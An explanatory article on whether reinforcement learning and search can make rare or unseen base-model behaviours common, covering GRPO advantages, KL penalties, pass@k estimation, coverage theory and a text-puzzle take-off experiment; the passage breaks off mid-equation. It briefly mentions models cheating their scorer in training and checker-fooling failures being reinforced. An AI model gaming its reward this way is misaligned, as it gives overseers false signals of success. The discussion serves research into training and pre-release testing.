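# Whether Reinforcement Learning and Search Can Find Behaviours Absent from a Base Model

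## Base models, reinforcement learning, search, and what "absent" can mean

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a family of methods that train a system on scored attempts at a task. A language model writes several answers to a question, a scoring procedure rates them, and an update to the model's weights makes the better-rated answers more likely. Developers rely on this training for models that solve mathematical problems and write software. Because RL can only score answers that the model produces, researchers disagree about how far it can take a model beyond its original abilities. Some think it mostly makes the model do reliably what it could already do occasionally, while others think it can build up behaviour that the original model would practically never have shown.

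The disagreement also matters for safety. A model may find a way to cheat its scorer during training, and people who test a model before release want to know whether a harmful behaviour they never observed is absent or only rare. Both problems depend on how much probability the model assigns to behaviours nobody has yet seen from it.

Researchers use the term "base model" in two senses. In the narrow sense, it means a model that has only gone through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. In the wider sense, it means the model that an RL run or search starts from, which may already have had instruction tuning (further training on requests paired with good responses). The wider sense suits the question better, as long as writers state each time which kind of model was used.

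### The probability of a token, a text and a behaviour

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position the network computes one number, the logit $z_i$, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The probability of a whole output $y$, given a prompt $x$, is therefore a product over its tokens:

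$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

In RL, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The model is a policy because it defines a probability distribution over its outputs. A rollout is one complete attempt sampled from the policy.

Products of this kind shrink fast. If each of 100 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the whole text has a probability of about 1 in 38,000. Almost any exact string is therefore improbable, even if it is an ordinary thing for the model to write. People usually care about a behaviour, meaning a set of strings that all count as doing the same thing. The probability of the behaviour is the sum of the probabilities of those strings.

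Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) made the point for computer programs in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, which introduced OpenAI's Codex model. Older evaluations compared generated code with a reference solution, so they didn't properly credit programs that did the same job but were written differently. Chen and colleagues instead ran the code against unit tests, small automatic checks of what a function returns, on 164 hand-written problems. In one problem, the task was to write a function that adds one to every number in a list. A single sample from the largest Codex model passed the tests with probability 0.9, although any particular way of writing the function may be much less likely. The probability was 0.17 on a problem about summing certain odd numbers and 0.005 on one about decoding a scrambled string.

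A claim that a model lacks some behaviour means little without a definition of which outputs would count as that behaviour. For example, solving a problem by one particular trick may be thousands of times rarer than solving it by any method.

### One step of reinforcement learning

Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, reduces the central update to one line:

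$$\Delta\theta \propto \Psi \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $s$ for the situation (the prompt and the text so far) and $a$ for what the model did next. The gradient term is the direction to move the weights to make $a$ more likely. If the score $\Psi$ is positive, the update makes $a$ more likely, and if it is negative, less likely. An unsampled output has no term in the update, so reward doesn't affect it directly. Its probability can still change, because the same weights produce every output and an update that favours one text also favours similar texts.

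In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check determines the reward. Lambert, in *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, gives the example of asking a model for the sum of all primes below 20. A short program extracts the final answer and assigns a reward of 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. Training repeatedly samples several answers to each of several questions, adjusts the weights to make the correct ones more likely, and returns to the same questions later. Instruction tuning typically makes one or two passes over its data, while RLVR can make hundreds or thousands.

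A reward of 1 means more on a question that the model nearly always gets wrong than on one it nearly always gets right, so most algorithms compare each reward with some baseline. Older methods train a second network, a critic, to predict how well the model will do. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, dispenses with it, and this saves a good deal of memory because the critic, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) notes, is typically as large as the model in training. GRPO samples a group of $G$ rollouts on the same prompt and measures each against its peers. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026), a paper on language models and the game of Go, writes the resulting score, the advantage, in full:

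$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Suppose one rollout in a group of eight is correct. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the correct rollout gets an advantage of +2.65 and each of the seven failures gets −0.38. The update strongly reinforces the correct rollout, and over many steps such updates can make a rare behaviour common. If all eight rollouts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. GRPO can therefore learn from a prompt only when its rollouts differ in reward.

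Developers often add a cost for moving away from the starting model. They keep a frozen copy of it, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and maximise reward minus a penalty, which Lambert writes as

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right)$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average, over outputs of the current policy, of the logarithm of the ratio between the probability the policy gives an output and the probability the reference gives it. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and infinite if the policy can produce an output to which the reference gives zero probability. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalised.

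The KL penalty for switching fully to a behaviour grows only with the logarithm of its rarity, so it discourages rare behaviours without ruling them out. Suppose the base model shows a behaviour once in 10,000 rollouts, and training makes the policy show it every time without changing the proportions among the outputs that express it. The divergence is then ln 10,000, about 9.2. For a behaviour that starts at one in a million, it is 13.8. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, a full switch to the one-in-10,000 behaviour scores higher than leaving the policy unchanged whenever $\beta$ is below about 0.11. When every rollout in a group fails, only the KL term remains in the gradient that *DeepSeekMath* derives, and it pulls the policy back towards the reference.

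The penalty is standard in RL from human feedback, where a learned model of people's preferences supplies the score. It is less common in RLVR, and Lambert notes that many implementations for reasoning models switch it off.

### Population-based search

Search can improve a collection of candidates instead of changing the model. The candidates may be programs, prompts or even sets of model weights. In each round, the search makes variants of some candidates, scores them and keeps a selection to build on in the next round. A language model can supply the variants. Google DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis leads, built AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that found a new way of multiplying matrices. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, describes it as exploring the space of computer code.

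RL and population-based search both select among sampled attempts. RL stores its progress in the model's weights, which shifts the distribution that later rollouts come from. A search over programs stores its progress in the programs, which typically go back into the next prompt for the model to improve. After many rounds, a model with fixed weights can reach a program that it would have had almost no chance of writing in a single attempt, because each round needs only one improvement that the model makes reasonably often.

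### Four meanings of "absent"

Taken literally, an absent behaviour has a probability of exactly zero. Softmax never produces a zero, because the exponential of any finite number is positive, so every token has some probability at every position, and so does every finite string. But the sampling procedure can reduce some of these probabilities to zero. Chen and colleagues used nucleus (top-p) sampling with a threshold of 0.95, which keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to 95% and discards the rest. If the leading token has a probability of 0.96, a runner-up at 0.03 is discarded, although plain sampling would pick it about once in 33 tries. Rollouts sampled this way cannot contain any behaviour that requires a discarded token, no matter how many one draws. Turning the truncation off removes this limit, but someone who forgets that it is on may wrongly conclude that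 the model itself gives the behaviour zero probability.

Much more often, the probability is positive but too small for the number of samples taken. A behaviour that occurs once in a million rollouts has a 0.1% chance of turning up in 1,000 of them and is nearly certain to turn up in ten million. Whether a behaviour counts as absent therefore depends on the sampling budget, and so does whether RL is described as sharpening or discovery. Sharpening means moving probability towards outputs that the base model already produces at a measurable rate. Discovery means making a behaviour reliable when the base model did not show it within a stated budget. The same training run can count as discovery against a budget of 100 samples and as sharpening against a budget of 100,000. Some of the disagreement about RL comes from this dependence on the budget, and a larger budget would settle it.

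A behaviour's rate also depends on the prompt. The same model may almost never reply in Welsh to a question in English, but do so nearly every time the question is in Welsh. Elicitation means any prompting, training or search that draws out what a model can already do in some form. When a behaviour is missing under one prompt and present under another, eliciting it may take no training. But an RL run samples on its own set of training prompts, so the rates under those prompts are the ones that matter for training. A tester who finds no sign of a behaviour under one prompt has little evidence that it will be absent under another.

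Finally, a behaviour can be absent as a whole even when the model can do every part of it. A model may carry out each of ten operations separately, yet never complete all ten in a row. If each step succeeds independently with probability 0.5, the whole sequence succeeds about once in 1,024 attempts. If the probability is 0.1, it succeeds about once in ten billion. Chen and colleagues found a similar weakness in Codex, which had trouble with descriptions that strung together long chains of operations. Arithmetically, this is another case of a behaviour too rare for the sampling budget, but the remedy is different. Where the parts are common, training can reward shorter tasks first, or a search can keep intermediate results, so neither method depends on the model producing the complete sequence by chance.

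### Measuring rare success, and what zero successes prove

The usual measure of what lies within a model's reach is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled attempts at a problem succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$. Nobody knows $p$, so experimenters draw a larger number of samples $n$, count the $c$ correct ones and estimate. Chen and colleagues used

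$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

and averaged the result over problems. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of $k$ samples out of the $n$ that contain no success.

Suppose 200 samples contain one correct answer, and $k = 100$. Half of all selections of 100 include the correct sample, so the estimator of Chen and colleagues gives 0.5. A more obvious method would put the observed rate of 1/200 into $1-(1-p)^k$, which gives 0.39. On a single problem, the one success may be luck, so the methods need to be compared on their averages over many sets of 200 samples. If the true rate is 0.005, the true pass@100 is 0.39. Some sets will contain no correct answers, and others will contain one, two or three. Across all sets, the estimator of Chen and colleagues averages 0.39, whereas the obvious method averages about 0.33. The obvious method is biased downwards,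 most seriously where successes are few.

A model can solve many more problems when it is sampled repeatedly. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample each and 70.2% with 100. Results also depend on the sampling temperature, a number that divides the logits before the softmax, so that a higher temperature spreads the probability more evenly. For a mid-sized Codex model, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 gave the best pass@1 and 0.8 the best pass@100, since variety helps when only one attempt in a hundred has to succeed. An experimenter who samples only at low temperature will underestimate what a base model can do. Researchers use "coverage" to mean how much probability the base model gives to good outputs. In experiments, it usually means the share of problems that the model solves when given many samples.

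If an attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ independent attempts all fail is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for $p$ gives a value close to $3/n$, which is the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this formula for samples larger than 30 to surgeons who had not yet seen a given complication in their patients. The same formula applies to language models. If a behaviour never appears in 1,000 rollouts, it may still occur at a rate of 0.3%, and at that rate an RL run of a million rollouts on the same prompt would produce it about 3,000 times. Lowering the limit to one in a million requires about three million rollouts without a success.

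The formula assumes independent samples with the same chance of success. A thousand failures therefore set an upper limit on that chance only for the prompt, temperature and truncation used. If truncation has removed the behaviour, even a billion failures are no evidence of how likely the untruncated model is to produce it.

### Why the record in board games does not simply carry over

The best-known cases of RL going beyond what people do come from games. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page, one network selected moves and another predicted the winner. The program first learned from thousands of expert games and then played against versions of itself. Professional commentators at first took its 37th move in the second game against Lee for a mistake. Google put the chance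 of a human playing that move at 1 in 10,000.

The 1 in 10,000 figure estimates how likely a human was to play move 37, not how likely AlphaGo was to choose it. The professional player Fan Hui, whom Google Arts & Culture quotes, attributed the figure to AlphaGo's own calculations. Humans can find moves with these odds, since Google gave the same figure for the 78th move of the fourth game, which Lee played and which won him that game. Odds of 1 in 10,000 aren't especially rare for a training run either. A player who put stones on free points at random would have chosen move 37 about once in 325 tries, so human habit made the move some thirty times less likely than chance. Learning from people can therefore suppress a good option as well as suggest one.

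Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, trained a program, AlphaZero, without human games, starting from random weights and the rules. For each move in training, the program searched ahead with 800 simulated continuations, and the network learned to predict the moves the search favoured and the result of the game. Random noise in the search kept unusual moves under consideration. After training, AlphaZero lost none of 100 chess games against Stockfish, then a leading chess engine. During training it had independently discovered the twelve most popular human openings. Because the network started with random weights, these results cannot be explained as the sharpening of a skilled starting model.

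Language models differ from AlphaZero first in the number of attempts they get during training. AlphaZero trained on 44 million games of chess, 24 million of shogi (Japanese chess) and 21 million of Go, and the chess run took nine hours on several thousand specialised chips. An illustrative RL run of 1,000 updates with 1,024 rollouts each produces about a million rollouts. Large commercial runs may be far bigger, but long texts are slow to generate. Lambert reports that the final training run for Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, an open reasoning model, took nearly four weeks on 220 processors.

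The space of possible outputs is also much larger for a language model. AlphaZero chose among at most 362 moves in Go and 4,672 encoded moves in chess, and it set the probability of every illegal move to zero. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has that many options at every step, nearly all of them useless and none of them illegal. There are at most about $10^{512}$ possible Go games of 200 moves, compared with $10^{5000}$ possible texts of 1,000 tokens. Self-play also helps because the same network plays both sides, so one of them wins every decisive game, however badly they play. On a hard mathematical problem, by contrast, every rollout in a group can fail.

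A language model makes up for this with its starting distribution. With random weights and a vocabulary of 100,000, it would produce any particular five-token answer about once in $10^{25}$ attempts, so starting from nothing, as AlphaZero did, would be hopeless. Pretraining moves most of the probability onto sensible text, which makes correct solutions frequent enough for RL to find. Lambert reports that RL for reasoning seems to have become viable only with the leading models from about 2024 onwards, and describes it as turning behaviours that work sparingly in the base model into robust ones. Depending on the starting distribution also has a drawback, and move 37 is a small example of it. A distribution learned from human text makes human-like solutions easy to sample, but it can make a good solution that people seldom write too rare to appear in any practical number of rollouts.

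## How reward turns a rare success into a common behaviour

A success that occurs once in 10,000 attempts can become routine under RL, because each reward makes the next success a little more likely. Progress starts very slowly and then speeds up, so a training run may end before any improvement is visible. A simple case with two outcomes shows how slow the start is, and experiments on small models with a known starting point show how far the arithmetic holds.

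### How fast a rare success grows

Suppose a model either succeeds, with probability $p$ and reward 1, or fails, with reward 0. With two outcomes, the softmax depends only on the difference $z$ between their logits, and $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The slope of this curve is $p(1-p)$. The expected reward is $p$ itself, so gradient ascent with learning rate $\eta$ moves $z$ at the speed

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = \eta\, p(1-p)$$

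Moving $z$ changes $p$ by the slope once more, which gives

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\, p^2(1-p)^2$$

Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) derived the same squared term in *Ray Interference* while studying why RL stalls on plateaus. They traced one factor of $p$ to the fact that an RL system learns from its own attempts, so a system that seldom succeeds produces little worth learning from. In supervised training on correct answers, every example shows a success, however rarely the model would produce one itself, so the learning speed is proportional to $p(1-p)^2$, with only one factor of $p$.

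Solving the RL equation gives the time needed to go from a starting rate $p_0$ to a success rate of one half, in units of $1/\eta$:

$$T = \frac{1}{p_0} - \frac{1}{1-p_0} + 2\ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}$$

For small $p_0$ the first term dominates, so take-off time grows roughly as $1/p_0$. It is about 108 units when the success rate starts at 1 in 100 and about 10,000 when it starts at 1 in 10,000. In the second case, nine tenths of that time passes before the success rate reaches 1 in 1,000. A plot of the average reward would look flat for most of the run and then jump. Supervised training starting from 1 in 10,000 would take about 10 units.

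The exact speed depends on the algorithm. GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of rewards in the group, which gives rare successes more weight. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) gives the advantage of a success as $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, where $p$ is the success rate. When $p$ is 1 in 10,000, a success gets an advantage of about 100 and a failure about −0.01. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom et al., 2026) shows that the division lowers the exponent in the growth equation from 2 to 3/2, so take-off time grows as $1/\sqrt{p_0}$, where $p_0$ is the initial success rate. A success that is 100 times rarer at the start therefore takes only ten times as long to take off.

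Both results assume that $p$ is known exactly. A real run estimates it from one group, and in a group of 16 with a single success the advantage is $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.9, instead of 100. When successes are so rare that a group almost never contains two, take-off time therefore grows as $1/p_0$ again, although dividing by the standard deviation still makes the success rate grow about four times faster for groups of 16.

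A real model has far more than two possible outcomes, so a rare success can become rarer before it becomes more common. Suppose the model uses a familiar method 70% of the time, for an average reward of 0.8, fails outright 29.9% of the time, and uses a rare method that always works in the remaining 0.1%. The rare method earns more than the overall average of 0.56, so its logit rises. But the model samples the familiar method 700 times as often, and its logit rises nearly 400 times as fast. Since the probabilities must sum to one, the rare method's probability falls.

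*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) reports that, in a toy simulation, training first reinforces likely but second-rate actions and overlooks the rare best one. Longer training may still reach the best action once the common ones have stopped improving. Formal results on softmax policies are consistent with this. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) bounds the gap to the best possible reward after $t$ steps by $5/(c^2t)$, where $c$ is the lowest probability the best action has had so far. If $c$ is 10 times smaller, the bound is 100 times larger. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) constructs a chain of decisions in which the best action's probability keeps dropping while training works through the earlier decisions. Both formal results describe worst cases with exact gradients, and sampling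 adds a further difficulty.

### Nothing happens before the first success

The growth equation describes an average over infinitely many samples, and its gradient is positive for any $p$ above zero, however small. But a training run estimates the gradient from a limited number of rollouts, and until one of them succeeds, the estimate contains nothing that favours success.

In GRPO, all advantages in a group are zero when every rollout receives the same reward, whether they all failed or all succeeded. *BV-Blend* (2026) notes that the standard deviation in the denominator is also zero in this case, but a small constant added to it keeps the advantages at zero instead of undefined.

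A group of $G$ rollouts contains at least one success with probability $1-(1-p)^G$, the same formula as for pass@k. For $p$ = 1/10,000 and $G$ = 16, this probability is about 0.0016. A run of 200 updates with 32 groups each has 6,400 groups, or 102,400 rollouts. At the initial success rate, it would contain about 10 successful groups on average, or one every 20 updates. A run of only 400 groups would have a 53% chance of containing no successes, so two runs with identical settings may end very differently.

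*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested training on problems where every rollout earned the same reward. It used 190 competition problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematical model, had either solved in all 512 rollouts or failed in all 512. The KL penalty dominated the update on these problems, so training mainly kept the policy near its starting point.

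Failed groups also correlate with poor results across a whole run. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compared two variants of GRPO at successive stages of training and found a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems with no correct rollout and relative performance. This doesn't show that failed groups cause poor performance, because a weaker model also fails on more problems. Developers have several methods to avoid wasting computation on such groups. According to *EP-GRPO* (2026), DAPO replaces groups with equal rewards by sampling again, while GRESO predicts which prompts will be uninformative and skips them. Both shift effort towards problems that the model sometimes solves, but skipping a problem that it never solves doesn't help it find a first success.

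Rad and colleagues show that in the two-outcome model, a rare success still becomes more common on average when the checker makes errors, provided the checker passes correct answers more often than wrong ones. This holds even when false rewards far outnumber real ones. For example, if the checker wrongly passes 1% of failures and the true success rate is 1 in 10,000, there are about 100 false rewards for each real one. The errors only slow the growth. Their experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks, in which they deliberately added errors to the rewards, reproduced the predicted boundary. However, the two-outcome model treats all failures alike. If one kind of failure reliably fools the checker, that kind has its own rate of reward, and the same growth equation applies to it.

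### Where a KL penalty stops the growth

With a KL penalty, training no longer has an incentive to raise the success rate all the way to one. For the objective of expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, the best possible policy has a closed form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The number $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The objective equals $\beta \ln Z(x)$ minus $\beta$ times the divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is smallest, at zero, when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum.

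If success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0, the optimum multiplies the odds of success by $e^{1/\beta}$. For $\beta = 0.1$, this factor is about 22,000, which raises a base rate of 1 in 10,000 to about 69%, but a base rate of 1 in 100 million to only about 0.02%. The result is very sensitive to $\beta$. Halving $\beta$ to 0.05 increases the factor to about 485 million and raises even the rarer success rate to 83%.

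GRPO's division by the spread weakens the restraint further. The spread of a reward that is either 0 or 1 is never more than 0.5, so the division at least doubles the gap between success and failure. Mroueh derives the success rate that repeated rounds of GRPO approach and proves that it is above the base rate. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a negligible smoothing constant, his formula gives a success rate of at least 83% from a base rate of 1 in 100 million. His analysis again assumes that the algorithm knows the success rate exactly, and that the policy can reach the optimum in each round. It does not establish how many rollouts training needs, and a run that never samples a success stays at its base rate.

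If a behaviour has zero probability, multiplying that probability by any factor leaves it at zero. Rad and colleagues conclude that RLVR cannot reliably expand a model's abilities beyond behaviours to which the base model gives some probability. Taken literally, this excludes little, because only truncation makes a probability exactly zero.

### Coverage and the cost of exploration

The optimum also provides a way to measure how well a base model covers good answers. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, use the largest ratio between the probability that the optimal policy gives an answer and the probability that the base model gives it:

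$$C_{\text{cov}} = \sup_{x,y} \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

This coefficient is roughly the number of answers one has to draw from the base model before a good one appears by chance. In the example with $\beta = 0.1$ and a base rate of 1 in 10,000, it is about 0.69/0.0001, or 6,900. It cannot exceed $e^{1/\beta}$ when the maximum reward is 1.

Foster and colleagues separate two costs of exploration: the number of answers that somebody or something has to score, and the number that the model has to generate. They prove that poor coverage necessarily raises the second cost. Any algorithm in their framework must either score at least an eighth of all possible answers or generate, up to a constant, at least

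$$\min\left\{e^{\beta^2 d/2},\; e^{1/(2\beta)},\; C^*\right\}$$

answers, where $d$ is the number of features that describe an answer and $C^*$ is a ceiling on the coverage coefficient of the problems considered. The proof hides a single good answer where the base model rarely looks. An algorithm can then search blindly through the settings of the model, at a cost that grows exponentially with $d$, or it can keep sampling from the base model until the answer turns up.

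An earlier algorithm, XPO, keeps the number of scored answers low whatever the coverage by adding a bonus for exploring, but nobody knows how to run it efficiently. Foster and colleagues' alternative, SpannerSampling, draws many answers from the base model and requests scores only for those that differ enough from answers it has already scored. It needs only a modest number of scores, but the number of answers it generates grows with a power of the coverage coefficient. For mathematics and code, where a program does the scoring, generating answers often takes more compute than scoring them, so good coverage matters most there.

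The theorem makes three strong assumptions: the policies have a form equivalent to retraining only the last layer of a network, the best policy belongs to that family, and the learner can access the model only by sampling from it. The lower bound is also for a worst case, in which failed attempts don't help locate the good answer. Problems with more structure can be easier. Foster and colleagues show that, under a further assumption about the best policy, exploring step by step requires coverage only of single tokens rather than whole answers, which is much easier to achieve. The coefficient also does not always measure how hard a behaviour is to find. For a base rate of 1 in 100 million and $\beta = 0.1$, it is only about 22,000, because the optimal policy itself hardly ever shows the behaviour.

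Pretraining determines how good the coverage is at the start. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define a coverage profile for a model $\hat\pi$ measured against a target distribution $\pi$:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi) = \Pr_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

A model's coverage can be measured by the share of target answers that it produces at least $N$ times less often than the target distribution does, so a lower share means better coverage. A low share is provably necessary and sufficient for success when one draws about $N$ answers and keeps the best. For the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO, researchers only suspect that some form of coverage is necessary.

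Developers usually judge pretraining by cross-entropy, which measures how poorly a model predicts real text on average. An average can hide what happens to rare answers. When Chen, Huang and colleagues trained models on a graph-reasoning task, the average divergence from the data kept falling while coverage sometimes got worse, and for large $N$ coverage predicted success better. A developer who picks the model version with the lowest loss may therefore get a worse starting point for RL.

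Chen, Huang and colleagues' main theorem shows that next-token prediction improves coverage at a rate that does not depend explicitly on the length of the answers, provided the training data contain good answers often enough and the model can represent the data. This guarantee applies to the bulk of the data, so an individual rare behaviour can still be missing. They illustrate this with a rare event. If the event occurs at a rate of 1 in 10,000 and there are 5,000 training examples, there is a 61% chance that none contains it. The model that best fits data without the event gives it a probability of zero. That model's average divergence from the true distribution is infinite, yet it fails to cover only one answer in 10,000, which is a small loss for most purposes unless the missing answer is the behaviour of interest.

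### The key, the hammer and the count of successful groups

Nobody knows exactly how often an ordinary language model's training data showed a given behaviour. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, avoided this problem by writing the whole corpus themselves. Their models play text puzzles in which obstacles block the exit of a room. For example, a key and a hammer lie next to a locked chest. In the normal version of the world, the key works 80% of the time and the hammer does nothing. In the changed version, only the hammer works. Every failure looks the same, so a player whose key has failed cannot tell which version they are in.

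If 5% of chests follow the changed rule, Bayes' theorem gives the probability of a changed lock after $k$ failures:

$$\frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.2^k}$$

The probability rises from 5% to 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. With only one try left, the hammer is the better choice once this probability passes about 44%. An ideal player therefore switches to the hammer after the key fails twice.

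Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues generated 9 million games per corpus and trained small models on them from scratch, most with 10.7 million parameters. A scripted player in these games switched tools with exactly the probability given by Bayes' theorem. The trained models copied this behaviour closely, choosing the hammer 56% of the time after two failures. RL then made them choose the better tool more often. After one failure, when the key is still the better choice, they chose the hammer 10% of the time, down from 22%. After two failures, they chose it 77% of the time, up from 56%.

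The researchers next made the correct switch rare. In most games of the new corpora, a different player kept using the key until it had failed four times, which was too late to matter under RL. By changing the mixture of the two players, the researchers could set how often the corpus showed a switch after two failures, from once in 23 opportunities to once in 23,000. They trained with GRPO, without a KL penalty and without dividing by the spread of the rewards. A standard run had 200 updates and 102,400 attempts. They counted a rule as learned if the probability of switching rose by more than 0.05, beyond measurement noise, and said that a run had taken off if the model learned more than half of the nine test rules.

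Of 210 runs, 138 learned none of the nine rules, 53 learned all nine, and only 19 fell in between. When the corpus showed the switch most often, RL made the switch common in 21 of 30 runs. When the corpus showed it in 1 of 232 decisions or fewer, RL did so in none of 90 runs, and it reduced the base model's small probability of using the hammer by between a quarter and a half. The three-outcome example predicts this decline, because the key usually works and so receives most of the reward.

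To predict which runs take off, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues estimate the chance $q_i$ that a single attempt by the base model at problem $i$ switches after two or three failures and wins. If a run presents each problem $r$ times in groups of $N$ attempts, the expected number of successful groups is

$$D = \sum_i r\left(1-(1-q_i)^N\right)$$

The sum uses only the base model, so one can compute it before training. Fitted to 400 runs, the relation between this count and the chance of take-off is

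$$P(\text{take-off}) = 1 - \exp\left(-e^{-5.75 + 3.47 \log_{10} D}\right)$$

A run has even odds of taking off when about 35 successful groups are expected. With 10, about one run in ten takes off, and with 80, about nine in ten do. Because the odds rise gradually, a single run near the threshold is weak evidence of what the method can do.

The count explains why larger groups did worse when the total number of attempts was fixed, although they found the hammer about as often. A second successful attempt in a group adds little, because the group already favours the hammer. Larger groups also mean fewer groups, and only a few of them can succeed, because one problem in 20 is a changed world and half of the step limits leave no time for two failures followed by a switch. These two figures give the third column below, for runs with the most frequent switch.

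| Attempts per group | Groups in the run | Groups in which a late switch could win | Runs that took off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25,600 | about 640 | 9 of 10 |
| 16 | 6,400 | about 160 | 9 of 10 |
| 64 | 1,600 | about 40 | 3 of 10 |
| 256 | 400 | about 10 | 1 of 10 |

Small groups are not best in every case. If every prompt could produce the rare success, and successes were so rare that a group almost never contained two, dividing the same attempts into groups of a different size would barely change the count.

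Repeating problems made runs more likely to take off. When Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues showed the model each of the 400 problems from the last row eight times, which also meant eight times as many attempts, all 10 runs took off. A second experiment held the number of groups fixed and spread them over fewer problems. Of 10 runs at each setting, 6 took off when each problem was shown once or 4 times, 8 when it was shown 8 times, and all 10 when it was shown 32 or 64 times. The formula gives about 6 for every setting because it uses the base model's success rate, but practice raises that rate during the run. After 100 updates, the rate had grown about sixfold on problems the model had seen eight times and 2.5-fold on separate evaluation problems. Without repeats, the rate on the evaluation problems had fallen to 0.7 of its starting value. The formula's count is therefore a lower bound when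 problems are repeated.

Restarting from the base model loses this progress. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues divided the same total budget into 1, 2, 4 or 8 fresh starts. At least one start took off in 9 of 10 seeds with a single start, but in only 7, 5 and 3 seeds with 2, 4 and 8 starts. Continuing a run that had failed to take off worked in 21 of 30 cases. An unsuccessful run may have made progress too small to notice, and it seems to do little lasting harm.

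The most important experiment for the question of absence retested the switch that appeared in 1 of 232 decisions in the corpus. No run had learned it on the standard budget. With four or eight times that budget, 15 of 20 runs did, close to the 15.1 given by the fitted curve. The researchers fitted the curve to runs from the same project, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be, but the change in outcome doesn't depend on the curve. Someone who had seen only the first 30 failed runs for this switch could have concluded that RL couldn't find the behaviour. According to the formula, a switch ten times rarer would need about 40 times the standard budget for an even chance of being learned.

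The threshold of 35 is specific to this set-up. In a comparison of 910 runs, the researchers varied the learning rate, the optimiser, the form of GRPO and the size of the model. In all thirteen settings, the number of successful groups predicted take-off better than the number of problems or attempts did. But a lower learning rate or a simpler optimiser doubled or tripled the number of groups needed, and a strong KL penalty or division by the spread raised it by about half. Under the two-outcome model, division should have helped. One possible reason it didn't is that the optimiser, AdamW, rescales its updates anyway, so larger advantages do little to speed up learning. The combined fit also failed to predict results for recipes outside the range it covered.

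The models had at most 85 million parameters and a vocabulary of 108 tokens, and there was only one kind of behaviour to discover. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues also examined OLMo-3-7B, an open model with real pretraining, but it won only 60% of normal games, mostly because it wrote invalid actions, so they couldn't run the RL experiment on it. To apply the count elsewhere, researchers would also need to know in advance which behaviour to look for and estimate its rate in the base model. In the puzzle, they could compute probabilities as low as 1 in 100,000 exactly, but for a loosely defined behaviour in a large model, even recognising a success can be difficult.

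### How a skill reaches a rule where the model never tried it

In one run, the model never tried the hammer on one of the nine rules during RL, yet its probability of switching to the hammer on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. Reward for that specific action cannot explain the increase, because the model never received any.

The explanation lies in shared weights. If an update reinforces action $a$ in situation $s$ with advantage $A$, it changes the probability of another action $a'$ in another situation $s'$ by approximately

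$$\Delta \log \pi(a' \mid s') \approx \eta A\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid s) \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a' \mid s')$$

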